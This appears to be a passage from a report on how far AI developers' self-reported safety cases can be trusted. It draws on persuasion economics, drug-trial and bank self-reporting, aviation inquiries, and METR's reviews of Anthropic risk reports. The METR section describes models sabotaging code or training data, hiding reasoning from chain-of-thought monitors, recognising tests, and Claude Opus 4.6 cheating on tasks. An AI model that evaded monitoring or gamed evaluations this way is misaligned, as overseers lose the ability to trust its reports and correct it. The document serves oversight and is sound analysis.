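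A developer can still convey some information by using a coarse scale. For example, it could rate its system "weak" if safety is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above. Readers then estimate safety at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A developer whose system is exactly at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the ratings. Below 0.3 it prefers "weak" and above 0.3 it prefers "strong", so readers can believe the rating even though they cannot check it.

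The number of ratings that can be credible depends on how far the developer's interests diverge from its readers'. Up to five different ratings can be credible if the developer wants readers to overestimate safety by only 0.02, but none can be if it wants them to overestimate by 0.25 or more. Ratings also can't be credible if the developer wants approval however unsafe the system is, because it would always choose the best one.

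A reader also learns more from an admission of danger than from a reassurance. In the example, "weak" narrows safety to a range of 0.3, while "strong" leaves a range of 0.7. This is one reason to take Anthropic seriously when it raises its own misalignment rating from very low to low. If a company gains by sounding dangerous, however, its reassurances are more informative than its admissions. "We are confident that our safeguards are robust" deserves no weight by itself if the developer would have written it anyway.

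Most false statements in a real safety case can expose the developer to lawsuits or lost trust. But it is much easier to prove that a company lied about the number of tests than about how confident it was, so liability makes factual statements more credible and does little for opinions. The model also allows for only one scale of safety, whereas a developer's interests may be close to the overseer's on bioweapons but far from them on, for example, the pace of releases. Its ratings could then be informative about the danger from bioweapons but not about the danger of releasing models too quickly.

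### Tests designed to be passed

So far the developer has learned the truth and then decided what to say. It can also influence readers earlier, when it decides which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can gain this way even if the result must be published and the reader knows exactly how the test works.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she would acquit everyone, and if the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent.

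The same numbers apply to an AI developer. Of every 1,000 systems, 300 are safe and 700 are not. The developer picks a test that all the safe systems and 300 of the unsafe ones pass. An overseer who sees a pass is 50% confident that the system is safe, which is enough for approval. The developer therefore wins approval 60% of the time, and half of the approved systems are unsafe. The overseer's reasoning is correct, because a pass has a likelihood ratio of 7:3, which raises the odds that a system is safe from 3:7 to 1:1.

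The overseer also does no better using the test than refusing every system. Approving at 50% confidence means that the overseer considers approving an unsafe system as bad as approving a safe one is good. With 300 of each approved, the harm cancels the benefit.

Raising the threshold forces the developer to choose a stricter test. The table shows the best the developer can do at each threshold if 30% of systems are safe.

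| Confidence the overseer requires | Unsafe systems that pass | All systems approved | Approved systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 37.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 2.3% | 31.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30.3% | 1% |

At a bar of 95%, the developer wins approval only slightly more often than it would with a perfect test, but it gains something however high the bar. Robertson finds the same for prosecutors, who benefit even if the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, provided they don't underestimate that aversion. Similarly, a developer that designed its test for a 50% bar would get no approvals from an overseer who required 95%.

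For an overseer, this means that an honest result from a fully described test can still be nearly worthless. The useful question is how often an unsafe system would pass. The fictional developer's choice of one attempt and no tools looks modest on the page, but it raises that figure. (A later section deals with rules that would change the developer's incentive to choose such a test.)

Experience with past approvals may not help the overseer either. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all maximised convictions, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so only 20% of defendants were guilty. If their investigations had been perfect, 40% of defendants would have been guilty. Similarly, an overseer who estimates how many AI systems are safe from how many passed is relying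 on whoever designed the earlier tests.

The model fits AI worst on concealment. A key assumption in Kamenica and Gentzkow is that the sender can't distort or hide the result, and the law requires their prosecutor to report the full outcome, but AI developers can often hide results. Frechette's experiment allows for cases in between. The sender announces a plan, learns the truth, and may then secretly revise the plan, but the original plan still has a fixed chance of deciding the message. Suppose the developer in the example above has a one-in-five chance of being able to turn a fail into a pass. A pass then leaves the overseer only 44% confident, so an overseer who needs at least 50% confidence to approve should refuse.

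Kamenica (2019), reviewing later work, describes the standard reader as one who understands how the information was produced and responds to it rationally. That is hard for someone who has only the public version of a safety case. The basic model also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs, which is rare in AI. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara) studies the case where their beliefs differ. If the developer starts out 90% confident that its system is safe and the overseer 30%, a pass on the lenient test above raises the developer's confidence to about 95% and the overseer's to 50%. The developer may then think the overseer is unreasonable for wanting more evidence, even though they agree entirely about the test.

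### Opponents with their own evidence

Milgrom (1981) asked how well an adversary system, like a court with two opposing lawyers, informs the decision-maker. In 1986, he and John Roberts showed that when informed parties want opposite things and can prove what they know, the decision-maker can reach the right decision without being sceptical or even understanding the parties' motives.

Suppose a trusting overseer assumes a safety of 0.5 unless somebody shows otherwise. The developer will publish any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. If a critic has the same results and wants the overseer to be more cautious, the critic will publish all those below 0.5, so between them they reveal everything.

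Both conditions are hard to meet in AI. The critic must have the evidence, and most outside critics have only what the developer has published. A rival company would like to see the developer delayed but knows little about its internal tests. Employees know more, but many would risk their jobs by speaking. The parties must also disagree about the matter in question. Five developers answering a government consultation may compete for customers and still all prefer that nobody mention a weakness they share. An overseer who counted the submissions would then be falsely reassured.

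### Do real readers distrust silence?

Unravelling depends on readers who assume the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in the laboratory with a two-player game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

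In theory, receivers should infer that a silent sender has a 1. If they guess 2 instead, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it, and any sender with a number above 2 gains by revealing it. Receivers should notice that senders hide only low numbers, and lower their guess until no sender gains by staying silent.

That did not fully happen. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. How much senders hid was closely related to how they expected receivers to react. Jin and colleagues found that those expectations were accurate on average, so senders who hid bad news had a fairly good idea that it would work.

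In the earlier example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer holds a result, and the overseer treats silence as uninformative, keeping its estimate at 0.5. The developer can now hide every result below 0.5, whereas a sceptical reader would have let it hide only those below 0.24. The average safety when the developer is silent is 0.30, so the overseer's estimate is 0.20 too high. Trusting readers therefore overestimate safety when the developer is silent, and they also give it a reason to withhold more results.

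Jin and colleagues observed this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. Overseers of AI are in much the same position, because they see few safety cases and seldom learn what a developer left out or whether its system was as safe as the developer claimed. Professional reviewers may be warier than players in a laboratory game, and they have more at stake. But they don't get the feedback they would need to become sceptical enough just by being professionals.

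### A developer that does not know the risk

In Grossman's model, the seller knows exactly how many apples are in the box, and the buyers know that the seller knows. No AI developer has such exact knowledge of the risk from its models. A perfectly sceptical reader could force the fictional developer to publish every score it has, but both would still be uncertain whether the risk was below one in ten million.

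The designed-test model works better when the developer doesn't understand the danger, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty either. Such a developer can still prefer a test that its system is likely to pass. It could not calculate the ideal test for its purposes, because that would require knowing how unsafe systems score, but it can easily choose a lenient one. For dangers that nobody understands well, an overseer should therefore worry more about how the tests are designed than about hidden results.

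The model under test may also be choosing what to reveal. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests thinking about this in terms of cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and persuasion, with an AI system rather than a company as the sender. If a model hides an ability, the developer has also been given selected evidence, and punishing the developer for concealment would not reveal the ability.

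AISI also asks how sensitive the persuasion model is to its assumptions once there are several dimensions, errors, or participants who are less than fully rational, which matters to anyone putting real numbers into these formulas. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion of the same model and persuasive AI, a participant expects that defining all the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. Even "safe" and "unsafe" are simplifications, since an AI model might be safe with novices and dangerous with experts. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than the figures. A missing result is stronger evidence of a problem when the result is more likely to exist, and a pass is weaker evidence of safety when an unsafe system would often pass too.

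An overseer deciding on a licence doesn't always need to know why evidence is missing. The developer may have hidden a bad score, avoided the test, or not known how to run it. In each case, if the claim depends on that evidence, the developer has not met its burden of proof. The reason matters more for what the overseer does next, because a concealed score, unlike a test that nobody knows how to run, casts doubt on everything else the developer has reported.

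## How much does self-reporting distort results in other industries?

The economic models predict which way an author with a stake in the outcome will slant a report, but not by how much. To measure the slant, researchers need a second record that the author did not control, and they have found such records in medicine and banking. In two aviation disasters, official investigators worked out how a misleading safety argument got past the people responsible for checking it.

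### Company-funded trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 studies of how such trials turn out. Those studies compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored trials of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than other trials to find that the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

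Those figures may reflect more than biased reporting. A company may fund trials of products it already has good reason to think will work, in which case sponsored trials would do better even if they were unbiased. It may also compare its drug with a weak rival treatment, which biases the trial's design even if the results are reported accurately. The sponsored trials did at least as well as the others on Cochrane's standard checks of trial quality, so a reader checking each method would probably not have found the cause of the difference.

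The evidence on whether sponsors miss harms is weaker, though this is what an overseer would most like to know. An earlier Cochrane review of 48 studies, which *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises, found that sponsored studies were less likely to detect harms. The 2017 update had too little data on harms to confirm this.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that published their full protocol were no less favourable to the sponsor than the rest. These were the most-cited trials, though, and doctors may cite successes more often than failures.

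The gap can be wider outside medicine. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a comparison of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the work. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, while seven of the other 19 did.

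### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

A researcher must compare two accounts of the same trial to separate selective reporting from real differences between drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this possible because it receives each trial's plan before the trial starts and requires companies seeking approval for a drug to report all the results. The FDA therefore knows which trials exist and what each one set out to measure.

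In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared successful, but the FDA judged that 51% had succeeded. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was inflated by about a third.

Part of the inflation came from missing trials. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the data, counts 23 trials without published results. But fluoxetine (Prozac), which had no missing trials, still looked about 10% weaker in the FDA's files, because the analyses in some articles were selectively reported. The difference for nefazodone was 41%. A reader who applied the average discount to every drug would have discounted some too much and others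 too little.

The comparison can't show whether companies withheld failed trials or journals preferred to print successes, but the effect on a doctor choosing a drug was the same either way.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The FDA had judged 15 of 30 trials successful, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, journals reported seven as failures and did not publish six. Five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone.

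The remaining two trials appeared in a single article with a positive result. The article pooled the trials and changed how patients who dropped out were handled. It gave the pooled result in the abstract but did not report the separate failures until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials by the original method, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Someone reading the article could have found the two failures, but would have needed the original plan to detect the change of method.

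Reporting had nevertheless improved. Journals accurately reported 47% of the unsuccessful newer trials, up from 11% of the older ones, and inflated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, although that test leaves out many of the doses that failed. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

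In between, medical journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had made registration and the reporting of results compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part, but say lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. Four drugs are too few to show which was responsible. Enforcement of the law had also been lax, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

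Even the FDA's files are an imperfect standard, because the companies designed and ran the trials. The comparison therefore measures selective reporting but misses any bias in how the trials were designed. It also covers only the drugs' effectiveness, not their harms.

### Banks that grade their own risk

Banks are in a position closer to that of an AI developer. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. The estimates determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank must hold. A supervisor approves each model, but the bank designs it, and a lower risk estimate lets the bank do the same business with less capital.

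A low estimate could also come from bad luck or a poor model. Three research teams looked for situations in which a bank that lowered its estimates to save capital would behave differently from one that was mistaken.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies loans by German banks, which began moving to new capital rules in 2007. Under the new rules, a bank's own estimates of default risk determined how much capital it had to hold. The supervisor had to approve each model first, so banks moved one portfolio at a time, and for several years the same bank had loans under both sets of rules. Two banks could also lend to the same firm in the same year under different rules. Both estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, and the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital.

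The gap can't come from riskier customers or a recession, because the firm and the year are the same. General incompetence doesn't explain it either, since the banks' estimates for their other loans didn't have this downward bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, so someone at the banks apparently knew the risk. With actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans.

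Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new rules, so staff do not seem to have gone back and lowered old estimates. The worst underestimates were for loans that banks issued after the reform. This looks like an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. An overseer who looked for altered figures would have found little, even though the figures were too low.

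In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each big bank must report its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the loan and another's averaged 69% above it, so some banks were evidently more cautious than others.

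The low estimates tended to come from banks that were short of capital and so had the most to gain from them. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with an estimated chance of default 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a typical estimate of 0.7%. The pattern also held for the same bank over time, as its capital rose and fell, which makes it less likely that these banks simply worry less about risk. Poor modelling would make some estimates too high and others too low, rather than consistently low.

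The relationship was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for large loans, where a low estimate saves more. The method compares banks only with each other, so if they had all underestimated a borrower's risk by the same amount, Plosser and Santos would not have detected it.

The third study compared banks' predicted trading losses with their actual losses. Banks report a daily "value at risk", a trading loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure, so its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100. If they exceed it more often, the bank reported too low a figure, however risky its trading was.

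Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 banks from 2002 to 2013. On average they were accurate. Accurate reports would produce 0.63 bad days per quarter, and the banks had 0.54. The average conceals a large change, however:

| Period | Bad days per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from accurate reports | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
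| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Banks overstated their risk before the financial crisis and understated it during the crisis, when accurate figures mattered most. Volatile markets could have made any risk model fail, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter. After a substantial fall in its capital (one standard deviation), a bank had 1.17 more days in the next quarter when its trading losses exceeded its own risk estimate.

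They also used a threshold in the penalties. Regulators leave a bank alone if it has had up to four bad days in the past year. From the fifth, it faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge. A bank just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to be cautious, while one already over it has less to lose. But the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly between the fourth bad day and the fifth. Banks on course to stay below the threshold averaged 0.28 bad days in the next quarter, and those on course to be over it averaged 2.38. The difference is large, but it is based on only 24 observations above the threshold.

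The three studies are strong evidence of deliberate, or at least motivated, underreporting, although none of them observed anyone's intentions. Banks underreported when they needed capital, when outsiders could not easily check their estimates, and when the penalty for one more error was small, so regulators might expect underreporting under similar conditions.

Closer supervision may not be enough. A review of this research, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), concludes that banks had less discretion when their supervisors were more distant from them, and it favours simple capital rules that do not depend on a bank's own risk estimates. An assessor embedded in an AI developer gains access but loses some of that distance.

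### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. A safety case completed the year before had concluded that the aircraft was acceptably safe.

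The danger in the Nimrod aircraft dated from the 1960s, when designers put fuel close to pipes at about 400 degrees. Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm because people had grown used to them. Later the air force flew the ageing aircraft harder and repeatedly postponed its retirement. Meanwhile the Ministry of Defence was reorganising, and its logistics branch was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry that reported in 2009, describes a shift of priorities from safety to business targets.

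The Ministry of Defence hired BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, to write the aircraft's safety case. Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The engineers and crews who used the Nimrod had no part in writing it, and few knew that it existed.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of them, H73, was the risk of fire from the hot pipe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

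The ministry's project team or an independent safety adviser could have caught this. But the team had put a relatively junior person in charge and, according to Haddon-Cave, did not read the reports carefully or check BAE Systems' work. It also never properly appointed an adviser to audit the case.

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as the independent adviser. It had not written the safety case, but it did not use that independence to scrutinise it. The inquiry found that QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial handover meeting, where he asked no searching questions. It did not check whether BAE Systems had dealt with each hazard properly, and it supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

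Anyone who opened this document's hazard list and counted the entries would have seen that the work was unfinished, and could have stopped it without mathematics or inside access. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave repeated a warning from an earlier rail crash inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. He still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly, and his inquiry recommended keeping them. The ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military airworthiness.

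### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. These representatives act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing's representatives did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and official investigations later reconstructed what went wrong.

The 737 MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. A single faulty sensor could set it off. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and considered the result catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, although some authorised representatives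 knew about it.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS acting alone, but had not simulated the failed sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings and made the cockpit much more confusing.

In 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. According to the transport department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. It had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if such training became necessary. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

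The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, one crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

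Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one to stand trial. Deception was only part of the problem. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently, partly because the information was scattered across many documents. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

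The Nimrod reviewers could have found the problem by reading the documents they had. The FAA's files would have helped it less, because they did not include the 2012 test result and some of its engineers were assessing a version of MCAS that Boeing had since changed. AI developers change their models, prompts and safeguards far more often than Boeing changed MCAS, so a reviewer of a safety case should first confirm that it describes the system now in use.

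Neither disaster shows how often self-certification fails. Investigators studied both because people had died, and safety cases that turn out to be right don't lead to inquiries. Large US passenger airlines went more than nine years without a fatal accident before April 2018, flying aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify. Delegation can evidently coexist with a very good safety record, at least for technology that regulators understand well.

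### Which outside records does AI have?

The figures from these industries can't be applied directly to AI. An overseer has no reason to think that AI developers understate risk by 25% because German banks did, and the amount of distortion varied widely even among antidepressants. The methods used to measure distortion are easier to apply, but each requires a record that the party reporting the results did not control, and most of these records are incomplete for AI. A later section gives formulas for correcting a known bias.

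| Record that exposed the bias | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA's file of planned trials | The developer's internal log of test runs | An outsider who receives the plan before the test |
| Trading losses and loan defaults | Security incidents, and attacks that get past safeguards | Numerical predictions to compare them with |
| Several banks' estimates for one loan | Tests of one model by the developer and by outside assessors | The same version of the model and the same test conditions |
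| Interest rates on the loans | The developer's own precautions and internal forecasts | Access for outsiders |

The first gap matters most for selective reporting. Anthropic's review of its past test runs is the beginning of such a file, but the company compiled it only after its security incidents. A log is more like a drug company's archive than the FDA's if the developer controls it and outsiders see it only when something has gone wrong.

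Incidents provide some record of outcomes. An overseer could compare OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control with the company's predictions, if it made any that specific. The main claims in a safety case are harder to check. Bank supervisors can test a claim that something happens one day in 100 within a few years, but a claim about one year in ten million can't be tested by waiting.

However, a developer can make smaller claims that outsiders can check. Suppose it says that a filter misses 1% of requests for help with a biological weapon. Outside testers who send 1,000 new requests of the same kind should get about 10 through. If they get 30 through, luck is a very poor explanation. An overseer who collected many such comparisons could learn whether a developer's estimates tend to be too favourable, though none would directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

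Overlapping tests are the most practical record for now, because government institutes and private assessors already test some models that developers have also tested. A field experiment on pollution auditors, described in a later section, also had a second team measure what the first had reported. The comparison works only if both sides test the same thing. If outsiders get a higher score than the developer because they gave the model better tools, the gap shows that the developer's elicitation was weak, but it doesn't show that the developer misreported its result. As with the banks, assessors who miss the same problems as the developer will agree with it.

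The interest rates suggest checking a safety case against decisions that depend on the developer's real opinion of the model, such as how many staff may use it, how closely to monitor it and what to promise customers. If a safety case says that a model can't do expert laboratory work while the sales team offers it to laboratories for such work, one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. An embedded assessor could look for such contradictions more easily than a reader of the public report.

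An overseer should be careful about relying on a developer's good record. The banks' trading figures were cautious for five years before they failed, and a supervisor in 2006 would have had good reason to trust them. Similarly, a developer may have reported accurately on models that were plainly safe, when no rival was close behind, but that is weak evidence that it will report accurately on a borderline model it urgently needs to sell.

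## What have reviewers with inside access found in AI developers' reports?

In medicine and banking, researchers measured the slant in self-reports by comparing them with records that the author did not control. In AI, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, has come closest to making that comparison. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published three reviews of reports by Anthropic, each based partly on non-public material. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in every review, but in the third it found that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish that conclusion.

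METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably affect that conclusion. None of the three reviews lists a critical issue.

### October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden flaw in code or poison its successor's training data. They concluded that this risk was very low but not entirely negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was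 unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model had not reached a higher level of autonomy. It also answered questions in writing and on calls.

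One of those answers turned out to be wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. The monitoring works less well if training has rewarded the model for making its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR's request for details led Anthropic to investigate, and it found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The mistake favoured Anthropic's argument, though nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic knew its first answer was wrong.

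The correction also strengthened METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that a model planning sabotage would have to do much of its planning in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR replied that training might teach a model to act on a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without putting the thought into words. Two of the three significant issues in the final review concern this possibility. The third is that Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of particular kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data, even though its argument depends on sabotage being too difficult for the model.

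An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so exchanges between METR and Anthropic had resolved more than half of the original 23. The issues concern reasoning and information, so the drop shows that Anthropic's report improved, not that its models became safer.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limitations. Some of what Anthropic told METR remained unverified, including estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4.

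### March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave the same rating. Anthropic again supplied unpublished material and answered questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It sent METR a draft on 11 February and a revised draft on 3 March, which removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

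METR had two larger objections. First, it expected the model to recognise as artificial many of the invented scenarios that Anthropic used to test its alignment. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often that happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. Second, METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring software skills, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The increase is uncertain because the setup and the checks for cheating differed, but such cases led METR to suspect that other faults remained undiscovered. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the alignment tests, though it agreed with the other three main claims.

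Its second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR's next review focused on.

METR softened some of its other objections because of information Anthropic shared privately. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first considered it a significant issue that the report disclosed so little about the scan. It then learned two facts that were not in the report: the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, and people had reviewed those exercises and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue to minor.

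Anthropic also disclosed a mistake that had made its model look more dangerous. It had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. That is a sensible way to treat any error, because a carelessly run experiment could have been wrong in either direction.

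METR again agreed with the conclusion. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities.

### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

The third review examined one section of Anthropic's company-wide risk report from February 2026. The section covered the danger that AI could automate scientific research, which might upset the balance of power between countries or speed up AI development. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low, on the grounds that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research.

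Anthropic's usual tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. In one internal set of research tasks, the model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most of them. On another set, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had chosen to rule out equivalence only for scores below 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether improvements to the software around the model could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

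For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR obtained the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up. Eleven staff chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", three said that a replacement was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the higher answers to clarify them. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

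But one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a significant issue. METR had missed the mistake in its March review despite having inside access, and had written that all five changed their answers to negative ones. The mistake emerged only in the correspondence for the later review.

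#### What the answers can show

Even without the counting error, the survey could not show that the risk was very low. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would both have chosen the lowest option. Fifteen people ended up with that answer, so each could have had any probability in mind from 0 up to 50%. The sixteenth could have had any probability at all. The average of all 16 opinions therefore lies between these limits:

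lowest average = (15 × 0% + 0%) / 16 = 0%

highest average = (15 × 50% + 100%) / 16 ≈ 53%

The table applies the same method to staff's first answers, counting "likely" as anything from 50% to 100% and "already possible" as 100%.

| | First answers | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |
| Range for the average | 22% to 66% | 0% to 53% |

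The average was at least 22% before the follow-up but could have been zero afterwards. The change may have been justified, since the five may have misunderstood the question. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the number of staff who thought the model met the threshold could only fall. A developer would make the same mistake by rechecking only the problems its chatbot solved. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

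METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting staff write down any percentage. If all 16 staff had chosen "<1%", the average would have been below 1%. If 15 had chosen it and one answer was missing, the average could still have been as high as 7%. With so few people, one missing answer can undermine a claim that the risk is very low.

These figures are opinions about what the model can do, so a 53% chance that it has the ability would not mean a 53% chance of catastrophe. But Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model lacked the ability. If there might be a nearly 50% chance that the model had it, Anthropic needed another argument, such as that its safeguards would prevent the harm.

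#### Wording and reasoning

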